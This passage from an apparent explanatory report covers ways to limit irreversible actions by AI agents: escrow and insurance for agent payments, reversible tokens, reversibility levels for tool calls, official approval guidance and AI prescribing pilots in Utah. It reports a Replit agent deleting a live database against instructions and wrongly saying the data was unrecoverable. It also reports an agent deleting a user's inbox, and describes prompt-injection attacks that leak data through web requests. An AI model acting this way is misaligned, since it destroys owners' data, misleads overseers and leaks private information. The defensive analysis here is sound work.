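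The companies that run agents are in the best position to measure the error rate, because they can compare each payment with the owner's instructions. DX Terminal Pro kept the records needed for this for 7.5 million decisions by its agents. Barton and colleagues used those records to report how many transactions settled, but not how many went against the owner's wishes.

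## Escrow, refunds and insurance as substitutes for reversal

Nakamoto expected buyers to use escrow to protect themselves when payments are final, and developers are now designing escrow for purchases made by agents. These designs keep the ledger final but delay payment to the seller. Other designs pay the seller immediately and have an insurer cover the loss if something goes wrong. Supporters of both approaches want much of the protection of a chargeback without a bank that can reverse payments.

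In *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026) accept that instant, final payments suit data and other small purchases that sellers deliver at once. They consider them wrong for a hotel room or a plumber's visit, because these cost more, customers often cancel them, and the seller should not own the money until it delivers.

### Authorize now, capture later

When a shopper pays by card, the shop can ask the bank to set the money aside and collect it only when the goods ship. Coinbase and Shopify, which provides software for online shops, copied this arrangement in the Commerce Payments Protocol, launched in 2025. A smart contract holds the buyer's stablecoins until the shop collects them. A third party called the operator sends instructions to the contract and pays the network fees.

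| Operation | Where the money goes | Who starts it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorize | From the buyer into escrow | Operator | Before the buyer's approval expires |
| Capture | From escrow to the seller, in full or in parts | Operator | Before the authorization expires |
| Charge | From the buyer to the seller in one step | Operator | Before the buyer's approval expires |
| Void | From escrow back to the buyer | Operator | Any time before full capture |
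| Reclaim | From escrow back to the buyer | Buyer | Only after the authorization expires |
| Refund | Back to the buyer after capture | Operator | Before the refund deadline |

The buyer signs terms that set the recipient, the token, the maximum amount, the deadlines and the operator's address, and the contract rejects any payment that breaks them. According to Base's *Security*, a document from the protocol's developers, an operator cannot steal the money, but it can fail to act, cancel a payment too early or charge the highest fee the buyer accepted. If the stablecoin's issuer has blocked the seller's address, the operator cannot capture the payment, even if the seller has already started to fulfil the order.

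Base now presents the protocol to developers alongside tools for accepting payments from agents. The buyer can start only one of the protocol's six operations, and only after the authorization has expired. Suppose the freight company's agent authorizes $100 for a $10 data file and an employee notices a minute later. The company has to ask the operator to void the payment, and the operator may work for the seller. An honest seller can take $10 and let the rest go back, but the agent signed for $100, so a dishonest one can take it all. A refund after capture also needs the operator's cooperation, and somebody has to supply the money.

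The protocol allows buyers to act as their own operators and void payments whenever they like. If they did, sellers would insist on capturing the money before delivering anything, and the buyer's payment would again be final.

### A hotel booking with three deadlines

The Commerce Payments Protocol has no link to a hotel's booking system, which sets its own time limit for holding a room. If the hold on the room expires before the escrow, the guest's money stays locked up for a room the hotel may have sold to somebody else. If the escrow expires first, the hotel may confirm a room for a guest who has already taken the money back.

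Mohammadkhani and colleagues, who work for the blockchain company XDC AI, published a draft in August 2026 that coordinates the two. Let *t*<sub>h</sub> be the time at which the hotel releases the room, *t*<sub>r</sub> the time from which the buyer can reclaim the money, and *t*<sub>c</sub> the last moment at which the hotel may confirm the booking. The draft requires

$$t_c + M < t_r \le t_h - \delta$$

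Here δ allows for clocks that disagree, and *M* is the longest a capture should take. The planned system allows 60 seconds to submit the capture, 120 seconds for it to enter a block, 30 seconds for clock differences, and the time the blockchain needs for finality. These total less than five minutes.

Suppose an agent wants a $500 room and the hotel will hold it until 6 p.m. The hotel would have to confirm by 5:50, and the buyer could reclaim the money from 5:59 onward. The seller's side puts these times, the price and the cancellation rules into a signed offer. The agent signs a hash of the whole offer, so nobody can change the terms later. The operator then moves the $500 into escrow.

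If all goes well, the operator's software asks the hotel's system to confirm the room before 5:50, receives a confirmation number and signs a receipt. The operator captures the payment, and the hotel gets $492.50 after a fee of 1.5%, the rate in the draft's example. The owner then has a short period, such as 24 hours, to challenge the payment, for instance if the hotel has no record of that confirmation number.

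If the owner cancels before capture, the operator can return the full $500. After capture, the refund depends on the hotel's rules. The owner gets $250 back if the rate is half refundable and nothing if it is non-refundable. The refund comes first from the hotel's account, then from money the system has held back from the hotel's sales, and finally from the operator's own pool.

To protect that pool, the draft limits the dollar value of refundable sales each seller can have outstanding and counts each offer toward the limit as soon as the seller's side issues it. Otherwise, a seller with $90,000 outstanding under a $100,000 limit could issue a hundred $1,000 offers at once and reach $190,000.

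If the hotel never confirms the room, the operator voids the payment. If the operator fails to do so, the owner can reclaim the $500 from 5:59 onward. If the hotel confirms in time but a network failure delays the capture past 5:59, the owner can still reclaim the money, and the operator has to pay the hotel.

The owner has much less protection if the hotel confirms in June and closes before the guest arrives in August. The challenge period ended in June. The default refund period, which is the longer of 30 days and the hotel's cancellation period, may have ended too. Even if it hasn't, the closed hotel's booking system would normally have to approve a refund. The draft leaves the owner's legal claims against the hotel intact, but the escrow no longer holds any money.

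Different purchases need different evidence of delivery. Software can check that a token has arrived on a blockchain, so token sales have no challenge period. For shipped goods and travel, the operator vouches, through its software, for what the seller's system reported. For a plumber's visit, the buyer has only the seller's word and gets longer to object, such as 72 hours. Payment for freelance work stays in escrow until the buyer accepts the work or an arbiter rules. A service business can also take a deposit at confirmation and the balance on completion. A hotel that did the same would leave the agent's owner with less money at risk if it closed.

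The signed receipt proves that the operator's software reported a booking at a particular time, which makes a false report easier to expose. Mohammadkhani and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove the hotel issued the booking. The draft contains no measured results. Its planned tests would run thousands of simulated bookings and introduce crashes, duplicate messages and network outages. They could show whether the deadlines work, but not how much money owners would recover after their agents' mistakes.

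When an agent places a wrong order, recovery depends mostly on the seller's cancellation rules. If the agent books the wrong dates at a rate with free cancellation, the owner can get a full refund, whereas a card dispute would probably fail. But owners pay extra for free cancellation. Suppose the flexible rate is $520, the non-refundable rate is $500, and the owner notices 90% of wrong bookings in time to cancel. As protection against errors, the flexible rate is worth the extra $20 only if the agent gets more than about one booking in 23 wrong. An owner might also choose it because their plans could change.

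### Insurance for money the agent has to spend

Escrow works only when the agent can do the job without the money being held. If a customer hires an agent to write a report, only the fee is at risk, so escrow can hold it until somebody has checked the report. A customer who hires an agent to exchange currency has to hand over the currency as well. The agent cannot exchange that money while it is in escrow, and once it is released, the agent can lose it before anybody checks the result. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, April 2026) proposed the Agentic Risk Standard to deal with both cases.

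In one example, a user named Andy has an assistant agent that hires a company's agent to exchange $10 from US to Canadian dollars. The two sides agree on a $2 fee, which goes into escrow, while the $10 itself needs insurance. An underwriter, a business that takes on risk in return for payment, asks Andy for a 20-cent premium. It also asks the company for $1 of collateral, a deposit the company can lose if its agent fails.

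Once both have paid, the assistant approves the release of the $10. Because the assistant is software, either Andy or the underwriter must also approve the release, so the underwriter can act as a second checker with its own money at stake. The hired agent makes the exchange through a bank and submits the bank's receipt. An evaluator compares the receipt with the signed agreement. If everything matches, the company gets its $2 fee and its $1 back, and the underwriter keeps the 20 cents.

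Suppose instead that the agent loses the whole $10 in a way the policy covers. Andy gets the fee back and files a claim. Under the rule in Hua and colleagues' simulation, the company's $1 goes towards the loss and the underwriter pays the other $9. At a premium of 20 cents, the underwriter breaks even if about one job in 45 fails this way. If Andy won't pay the premium or the company refuses to post collateral, Andy can cancel the job or accept the whole risk.

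The signed agreement determines what counts as a failure, which leaves a large gap in coverage. If Andy's assistant had asked to exchange $100 instead of $10, the hired agent would have carried out the agreement correctly and Andy would have no claim. A terrible exchange rate would count as a failure only if the agreement had set a minimum rate. The standard therefore covers errors by a hired agent better than errors by the agent that hires it.

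### What 5,000 simulated jobs showed

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs in which customers had to hand over money in advance. The median amount was about $55, though some were much larger, and the average chance of failure was 15%. Customers estimated the risk from a provider's last 100 jobs and bought insurance if their expected loss exceeded the premium. Providers agreed to post collateral 90% of the time when the underwriter asked for almost none, but only 10% when it asked for the full amount. When a provider refused, half the customers went ahead without insurance.

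When the underwriter knew the true risks and charged only its expected payout, customers chose insurance for about 45% of jobs. Their losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter finished $1,412 in debt. With a 10% markup, it finished $3,419 ahead. With a 100% markup, customers chose insurance only 13% of the time, and their losses fell by 24%. The collateral demands also stopped some risky jobs, which lowered failures by between 12% and 23%.

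An underwriter that underestimates risk can attract many customers and still go bankrupt. In one version of the simulation, the underwriter failed to detect any risk, so the pricing formula set the premium at zero. Customers chose insurance for 82% of jobs, and the underwriter ended up $67,483 in debt.

The reported fall in customers' losses does not account for the premiums they paid. At the lowest price, premiums should roughly equal the underwriter's payouts over time. Customers as a group therefore gained mainly from collateral that providers forfeited and from risky jobs that never went ahead. The simulation also treats failures as independent, which they may not be if many insured agents use the same model.

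Hua and colleagues did not try to match real failure rates, and they consider measuring risk the main obstacle to such insurance. An underwriter would need to know how often agents make mistakes with real payments, which test results and news reports do not show. Chandler Fang, one of the researchers, told Lichtenberg that the work was a first step and that more detailed models should follow.

An undo path reduces the average cost of errors, but insurance does not, even when it is accurately priced. In the earlier example, an owner who cannot reverse payments loses an average of $1.00 per payment. An insurer that adds 30% for its costs and profit would charge $1.30. The owner pays more on average in return for protection against a loss that could empty the wallet. The undo path lowered the average to 19 cents because it recovered money from the recipient.

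### When insured owners stop checking

Insurance can also lead to more errors by weakening the owner's incentive to review payments. In the earlier example of a $10,000 final payment, a $2 review cut the owner's expected cost from $10 to $4. A fully insured owner has no financial reason to pay for that review. If the insurer cannot tell who reviews payments, it must charge at least $10 to cover its expected payouts, which is more than twice the expected cost for an uninsured owner who pays for the review.

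Insurers usually deal with this by making customers bear part of each loss. Here, the $2 review would be worth its price to the owner only if the owner bore at least the first $2,500 of a loss. An insurer could instead require reviews and inspect the agent's records, but a reviewer who approved everything without looking would leave records similar to those of a careful one.

The simulation cannot show how large this effect would be, because in it a customer buying insurance does not change the chance that a job fails. Britain's scam refunds are also a poor guide to the size of the effect, because few consumers knew about them, whereas a company that buys insurance for its agent knows it is covered. Collateral gives the hired agent's company some reason to take care, though in the currency exchange the company risks only $1 of the $10.

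A dishonest owner could go further and fake a mistake by having the agent send $5,000 to a second wallet they secretly control, then filing a claim for a payment to the wrong address. The insurer would see a real transfer to an address with no name attached.

### Tokens that judges can take back

Insurance leaves the money with whoever received it. In *ERC-20R and ERC-721R*, Wang, Wang and Boneh (2022) instead proposed versions of Ethereum's standard tokens and NFTs that a panel of judges could return to the sender. Most of their examples are thefts, but they also mention an accident in May 2022, when the JUNO blockchain's community approved a transfer of $36 million to a mistyped address.

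Each transfer would stay open to dispute for a set period, such as four days. A payer who wanted the tokens back would submit evidence and a deposit. Judges would take a day or two to decide whether to freeze the tokens, and if they refused, the payer would lose the deposit. After a freeze, both sides could present evidence in a trial that might last weeks or months. The judges would then either return the tokens to the payer or release them to the holder.

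The recipient may have spent the money before the freeze, so the freeze follows the money to the accounts that received it. Suppose a stranger receives $100, keeps $50 and pays $25 to each of two shops. The token's contract would freeze $50 in the stranger's account and $25 in each shop's account. If the judges ruled for the original payer, each shop would lose its $25 even if it had already delivered the goods. The freeze would not affect payments the shops made before they received the disputed money.

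Careful recipients of reversible tokens would therefore want to wait. A trader selling ether for them would hold back the ether until the tokens were four days old, because a dispute could otherwise take the tokens away after the ether had gone. Traders could swap two reversible tokens immediately, since the judges could undo both sides of the trade. Wang and colleagues think this would push other tokens to become reversible too, and call reversibility "viral".

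The proposal suits thefts better than agent errors. A freeze request has to include evidence of an unauthorised transfer, but an agent's mistaken payment carries a valid signature from a wallet the owner gave it. The judges would have to accept honest mistakes as a reason for reversal and distinguish them from buyer's regret.

Letting payers recall money without judges would be simpler but easier to abuse. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier token design by Eigenmann in which the sender could take a payment back for 30 days, so a buyer could receive a service and then recall the payment on day 28.

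Under a Bitcoin proposal for "vaults", a withdrawal waits 24 hours before the recipient can rely on it, and a second key can cancel it during that time. An owner could keep the second key and let the agent start withdrawals. The owner could then cancel a payment to the wrong address if they noticed it within a day, but the delay would make the agent useless for purchases that sellers deliver immediately.

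Circle has chosen escrow over reversible tokens. On April 17, 2025, it released a smart contract that locks a payment for a set period, as CryptoSlate reported in *Circle introduces Refund Protocol to enable dispute resolution in stablecoin payments*. Circle's *Refund Protocol* lets an arbiter order a refund during that period and allows early withdrawals under separate agreements.

Circle's president, Heath Tarbert, raised the possibility of "some degree of reversibility for fraud" if all parties agreed, according to Unlock Blockchain. Arc, Circle's blockchain for institutions, would not do this by rolling back transactions. The parties would probably have to agree in advance, because a fraudster has no reason to agree afterwards. Because Tarbert was talking about fraud, an owner whose agent typed the wrong amount might not qualify. Circle's *How-to* explains how a willing seller can refund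 a stablecoin payment that has already settled.

### How agents get paid in practice

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how people use direct and escrowed payments. It covers ERC-8004, a standard that lets agents register an identity and collect reviews on a blockchain, from its launch in January 2026 to May 13. In a direct payment, the customer's USDC goes straight to the agent's wallet. In an escrowed payment, it goes to a contract that all customers of the Agent Commerce Protocol share. An evaluator may check the work before the contract pays the provider, minus fees, or refunds the customer.

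On the Base blockchain, 669 of the 122,798 reviews included a code that identified an x402 payment, and 668 of those payments went into the shared escrow. Because so few reviewers included a code, and those who used the Agent Commerce Protocol may have been more likely to do so, these figures don't show that nearly all agent payments use escrow.

Xiong and colleagues found that, among agents on Base with traceable direct payments, the median agent had received 70 cents in total and the average was $16.74. They could not calculate comparable figures for escrow because the deposits carry no job number and the contract pays providers at addresses other than their registered wallets. So it is unclear whether customers choose escrow for larger purchases, as its supporters would expect.

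Checking a seller's reviews first offers little protection to an agent that pays directly. On each of the three blockchains in the study, more than 98% of reviews came with no evidence that the reviewer had paid for or used the service. A single review with the top score costs about a quarter of a cent to post on Base and is enough to lift the typical agent's average rating above 90 out of 100.

### Mistakes that never reach the escrow

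All of these designs need somebody to judge facts the ledger does not record, such as whether a hotel confirmed a room or whether a payment was a mistake. Nakamoto had hoped to avoid the cost of such judgments. The designs give their judges different powers. An operator in the Commerce Payments Protocol cannot send money to an address the buyer did not approve, whereas the judges of a reversible token could take money from anybody who had recently received it.

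The table shows how each design would probably deal with three kinds of error by the owner's own agent.

| Design | Who decides | Money sent to the wrong address | Wrong item ordered | Badly priced trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Payments Protocol | Operator | Only if the payment is still in escrow and the operator voids it | If the seller agrees to a refund | No |
| Agentic Settlement Protocol | Operator, seller's booking system and sometimes an arbiter | No, if the agent paid outside the escrow | As far as the seller's rules allow | No |
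| Agentic Risk Standard | Evaluator and underwriter | No, if the hired agent followed the agreement | No, if the hired agent followed the agreement | Only if the agreement set a minimum price |
| Reversible token | Panel of judges | Only if the judges accept mistakes as grounds | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Vault with a 24-hour delay | Owner | Yes, if the owner notices in time | Yes, if the seller has not yet been paid | No, if the trade has to happen at once |

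An agent that makes an ordinary transfer bypasses the escrow. The owner could prevent this with a wallet that pays only into an approved escrow contract. The contract would then at least hold a payment to the wrong recipient, though the agent could no longer buy from sellers that don't accept escrow.

The savings from escrow depend on which errors the agent makes. Suppose half the losses in the earlier example came from sellers that never delivered, and escrow returned all that money. The owner's expected loss would fall from $1.00 to $0.50 per payment, which is still 2.6 times the $0.19 expected with the general undo path.

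Escrow helps least with trading. In the $50 million swap on CoW Swap, the trader received the amount in the quote they had accepted, so an escrow contract that checked delivery would have released the money. An insurer could have refused the claim for the same reason. With reversible tokens, the other side would have had to wait about four days before treating the trade as final, and few traders would offer a good price for a token they might have to give back.

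## Giving agents authority over other irreversible actions

If an agent wrongly pays out $5,000, its owner is no worse off once someone repays the money, but few other mistakes are as easy to correct. If an agent emails a patient's medical records to a stranger, a court can award the patient money, but the stranger still knows what the records contain. Agents can now also delete data, publish information, prescribe medicine and operate machinery, and only some of the protections used for payments work for these actions.

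### Harm that money cannot repair

Insurance can cover what an owner owes after an agent injures someone, but it doesn't undo the injury. If the expected-cost formula included the victim's harm as well as the owner's bill, the recovery rate for a permanent injury would be close to zero however well insured the owner was, so nearly all the protection has to come before the agent acts.

Owners also have less reason to be careful with these actions than with their own money. A disclosure or an injury mostly hurts patients, customers or workers, so an owner will spend too little on preventing it unless the law makes the owner pay for the harm. An overpayment also benefits whoever receives it, while a lost database or a broken arm benefits nobody.

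Limits set in advance still help with other irreversible actions, but they are harder to write than limits on payments. A wallet can block any payment above $10 because every payment has an amount. An owner can cap how many records an agent deletes in a day, but one record may matter more than ten thousand others, and a single email can disclose an entire customer list.

Other controls transfer more easily. A short list of permitted drugs works like a list of approved payees. A mail program that holds outgoing messages for ten minutes works like the Bitcoin vault, which gives the owner time to cancel a withdrawal. Engineers can limit a machine's speed, force and the area it can enter.

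### Five levels of reversibility

An owner who wants stricter rules for irreversible actions first has to decide which actions are irreversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes Reversibility Classes, a scheme in which ordinary code assigns each action a level before the agent takes it. The scheme is designed for agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to other software.

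| Level | Meaning | Example | Default rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading a database | Act without asking |
| R1, restorable | The agent or its owner can restore the exact earlier state | Saving a new version of code in Git, which keeps the old ones | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within a budget approved beforehand |
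| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the result or make up for it | Sending private information to an outsider | Never act alone |

A person can still authorise an R4 action. The code treats any action it doesn't recognise as R4.

Restoring an earlier state exactly requires a full record of that state. Whoever is responsible for the action must also already be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change.

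A blockchain payment meets only the first of these requirements. The ledger records every earlier balance in full, but the payer cannot restore the old balance, and the recipient already has the money. A wire transfer fails the same two requirements, but it would probably belong in R3 because the sender can ask the banks for a recall. A payment to an unknown blockchain address would usually belong in R4.

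The level can depend on the details of a request as well as on the tool. For example, previewing a change to a file has no effect, but making the change does. An owner can lower the level of a private file edit to R1 by saving a copy first, as long as the system confirms that the copy exists before the agent makes the edit. Saving a copy does not lower the level of a payment or a disclosure.

Waghmare and Sufi assume that each action succeeds as the agent requested. This assumption fits most agent errors, in which a tool correctly deletes the wrong file or pays the wrong person. It fits machinery less well, because the scheme leaves out malfunctions. A robot arm can put a container back on its old shelf, but not if it drops the container on the way.

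### What the first tests found

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools with help from AI. They put 62% in R0 and 21% in R4. They put 31 tools, or 6%, in R1, the only level at which an agent may change something without permission.

Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. The ratings matched the original classification for 75 tools. They were higher for 67, meaning that Sufi thought the action was harder to undo, and lower for six. The sample included all 31 tools originally classified as R1, but Sufi put only two tools in that level.

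This check was not independent. Sufi is one of the paper's two authors, and for 139 of the ratings, an AI system proposed the answers and Sufi approved them in batches. At least one proposal was wrong. The system put a browser search tool in R0 but missed an option that writes the results to a file.

Developers can also attach hints to MCP tools, such as marking them read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into levels for 481 tools, and the levels differed from their own classification for 118 of them. For 20 tools, the hints would have let an agent act without the approval that Waghmare and Sufi's classification required. The hints can't mark an action as compensable.

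To test the scheme, the researchers applied it to recordings of 2,158 agent runs, all with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Some runs included attacks, in which planted text tries to trick the agent into an action such as sending data to a stranger. The attacks succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of those the researchers could identify the action responsible. The scheme would have required approval before all 29 actions. A simpler rule, which requires approval before an agent changes anything but lets it read freely, would have required approval before 18 of them.

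The 11 extra cases all depended on how the system treats web visits. Fetching a web page looks like reading, but an agent can send private data to the site's operator by including it in the address. The system therefore treats any web request made after the agent has read data as R4, unless the site is on an approved list. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web visits as ordinary reading, their system also caught only 18. A simpler rule could also recognise this form of disclosure.

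The scheme did not reduce the number of approval requests. Over 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have made 1,904 requests, against 1,895 for the simpler rule. The agents completed their tasks in 770 of those runs, but only 119 of the 770 would have finished without an approval request. A rule that asked only before high-severity actions would have made 1,087 requests, but it would have caught just nine of the 29 attacks.

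Recordings cannot show whether a person would have refused a request, or what the agent would have done after a refusal. Waghmare and Sufi do not claim that their system reduces harm in real use or that all their levels are correct. As next steps, they recommend having several people rate the tools independently and running live trials that measure completed tasks and harm as well as approvals.

### Deleted data and backups

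In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, reported that a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database after he had told it to change nothing. The database held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. The agent wrote that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it.

Without a saved copy, the same error would have permanently destroyed the records. The case is also a reason not to let an agent judge for itself what it can undo. This agent was too pessimistic about recovery, which could have led Lemkin to give up on the data. An agent that overestimates what it can undo may delete something that has no backup.

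Even people who work on AI safety can make mistakes with agents. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox* describes how a director at Meta's superintelligence laboratory rushed to stop an agent from deleting her email. She called it a "rookie mistake". Many mail services keep deleted messages for a few weeks, so the damage depends on the service's settings and on whether the agent also empties the trash.

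Restoring a backup can erase work that other people have done since it was saved. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and someone else then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both edits. Software that merged the versions could keep the later edit, but when both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In another test, an agent created a database table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly the state it was in before the agent acted, but also deleted the new row.

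Bithumb had the same problem with the bitcoins its customers had already sold. In both cases, a mistake gets harder to undo as more people rely on it, so even with a backup, a daily check protects an owner less than it might seem to.

Recovery can also depend on details that no general label captures. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into web forms, closed the tab and tried to reopen it. Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three recovered unsaved text from an editor with formatting. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that an undo command is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone.

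### How often agents do things they cannot undo

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the best available figure for how often agents take irreversible actions. Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions that agents take through other software, from customers who build on its models. Only 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

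Anthropic found that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. The second figure is probably too high, because Anthropic's model Claude classified the calls, and staff who checked its work found that it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

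The share of irreversible actions was low because software engineering made up nearly half the calls, and programmers usually keep old versions of their code. The sample also gives more weight to a coding task with hundreds of small edits than to a job that takes one or two steps. The share may rise as agents move into other work.

Even if irreversible calls are rare, a large share of tasks can include one. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible call (1 − 0.992^100). These calls probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so the figure for a typical task should be lower. Anthropic did not measure how many of the irreversible actions were mistakes.

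Claude also scored the calls for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Agents that traded cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk. Agents that moved sodium and other reactive chemicals around laboratories averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Some of these actions may have been simulated. If the scores are roughly right, people supervised agents more closely when a mistake could injure someone than when it could permanently lose money.

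### Official advice on approval

Governments have begun to recommend that a person approve AI agents' actions when they are hard to undo. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the US agency CISA and other allied agencies, says people should be able to interrupt an agent's task while it runs, approve important decisions, and audit and reverse the results. The agencies list system resets and the deletion of critical records among the actions that need a person's approval. Until security methods mature, they want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency, as Cybersecurity Dive reports.

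According to CyberScoop, the agencies leave it to the system's designers, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. They also suggest having several agents approve actions of moderate importance, and adding a person's approval for the most important ones. As with second signatures on payments, the extra agents add less protection if they share a model.

IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, gives similar advice in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which recommends human approval for "high-stakes or irreversible actions". Taken literally, that would include every 10-cent payment on a blockchain. Elsewhere, the framework treats reversibility as one of several factors that determine how much harm an agent can do, along with its access to sensitive data and the range of actions it can take.

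IMDA gives the example of Dayos, a Singapore company that uses an agent to handle its staff's IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether the company could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a solution, but an engineer has to approve it. The agent does not touch the last 10%, which include security changes and new releases of live software.

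Dayos counts password resets and access requests as fully reversible, but Waghmare and Sufi put changes to access and passwords in R3, where the agent has to ask every time. If the agent gives the wrong employee access to salary records for an hour, Dayos can withdraw the access, but the employee will remember the salaries. The case study reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rate, so it doesn't show which classification is better.

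The agencies and IMDA both recommend starting agents on a small range of tasks and widening it gradually. The agencies add that organisations should be ready to take autonomy away after failures.

### Prescribing in stages

Utah is trying this gradual approach with medicine. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults who have not seen a doctor. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the service has three stages of physician review.

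ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the pilot's stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. For the next 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself, and a physician reviews them afterwards each day. After that, physicians review only a weekly sample.

The system can choose only from pre-approved topical treatments and does not treat severe acne. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* adds that patients check in weekly and that the company's clinicians take over if a patient needs another kind of drug or isn't improving.

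The later stages are reasonable because of the choice of treatment. If a physician finds a wrong prescription a day late, the patient can stop using the cream and probably avoid most of the harm. Reviewing prescriptions afterwards would protect patients far less if a drug's first dose could cause permanent injury. A physician would have to approve every prescription for such a drug, no matter how many patients the system had already treated.

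The first two stages are too small to reliably reveal rare errors. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases, so physicians might question up to four of the first 100. But if the system makes a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000, there is a 90% chance that it will make none in the first 100 patients and a 55% chance that it will make none in the first 600. The company also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which could have exposed rarer faults. If those tests missed a fault, patients have to rely on the short list of treatments to prevent serious harm.

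As ASCO AI in Oncology and KSL describe the plan, oversight loosens after a set number of patients rather than when the error rate falls below a set level. Nolla sends the state monthly reports on how many patients it has treated and what happened to them. It is also unclear whether federal law allows the pilot. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, including any requirement for the Food and Drug Administration to review the software first.

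An earlier pilot in Utah caused more controversy. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the system can act alone in that class. Reviewers then sample about 10% of renewals. Counting each class separately is a sensible precaution, because a good record with one kind of drug is little evidence of reliability with another.

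On April 20, Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended that the state suspend the Doctronic pilot, Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports. The Utah Department of Commerce defended the safeguards a day later in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), which reports that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The department's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* explains that a practitioner was still authorising every renewal about three months after the launch.

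The dispute is partly about how risky a renewal is. The state describes renewals as safe, routine requests that take up a lot of doctors' time. The consumer group Public Citizen disagrees in *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), pointing out that a patient's condition may have changed, a laboratory test may be overdue, or a newly added drug may interact with the old one. A rule about routine requests can help only if the system can first tell a patient whose health is stable from one whose kidneys have begun to fail, for whom a renewal is dangerous.

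### Reversible but harmful, irreversible but trivial

Reversibility is a poor measure of how much harm an action can do. An agent that switches off a hospital's record system for an hour can restore every record, but a patient may get the wrong treatment in the meantime. A 10-cent payment for the wrong data is permanent but hardly matters. Waghmare and Sufi recognise this and do not want their levels to replace judgments of severity.

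An owner therefore needs to consider how much harm would remain after any recovery, which is also the basis of the earlier threshold for reviewing payments. An agent could then make small final payments without approval, up to a cap. It would need approval to switch off the record system, even though someone could switch it back on.

Approval also loses its value if people grant it automatically. IMDA warns that constant requests lead to "alert fatigue" and suggests that organisations track how often reviewers reject an action and how quickly they respond.

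Anthropic found that newer users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it work without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people should be able to step in when it matters, and that rules requiring approval of every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

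That conclusion is convincing for code, where a programmer can stop the agent and restore an earlier version, but less so for an email or a blockchain payment, which may be complete before anyone reads about it. Owners could follow Anthropic's advice for most actions and still insist on approving the few that are both permanent and serious.

Asking only before irreversible actions would take up much less of a reviewer's attention. Anthropic judged 0.8% of calls irreversible, so an agent would ask about once in 125 calls. In the runs without attacks, Waghmare and Sufi's system would have asked for approval of more than one call in five. The two samples cover different work, and Waghmare and Sufi also require approval for actions that someone could make up for or reverse with effort. But much of the burden clearly depends on which actions an owner requires approval for.

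### Small steps and the cost of waiting

Judging actions one at a time can miss a harmful sequence. Suppose an agent deletes a backup to free up space, which seems safe because the original files still exist. A week later it deletes the originals, which seems safe because its notes mention a backup. Either deletion alone would have been recoverable, but together they destroy the data. A system can catch this only if it checks that the backup still exists when the agent tries to delete the originals.

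Disclosures can add up in the same way. An agent might publish a patient's age in one report, their town in another and their rare diagnosis in a third, and a reader could then identify the patient. Waghmare and Sufi's system catches one simple sequence, in which an agent reads data and then contacts an outside site, but it has no general way to recognise facts that are revealing only when combined.

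Errors can build up too. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads later steps to order far too much or too little stock. Each order looks normal to a reviewer who doesn't check where the figure came from.

Asking for approval also takes time, and waiting can do permanent harm. The Australian agency and its partners recommend that an agent stop and refer the matter to a person when it is uncertain. That is good advice for an agent about to delete a file, because the deletion can wait, but it could be bad advice for one operating a crane that is holding a heavy load as the wind rises.

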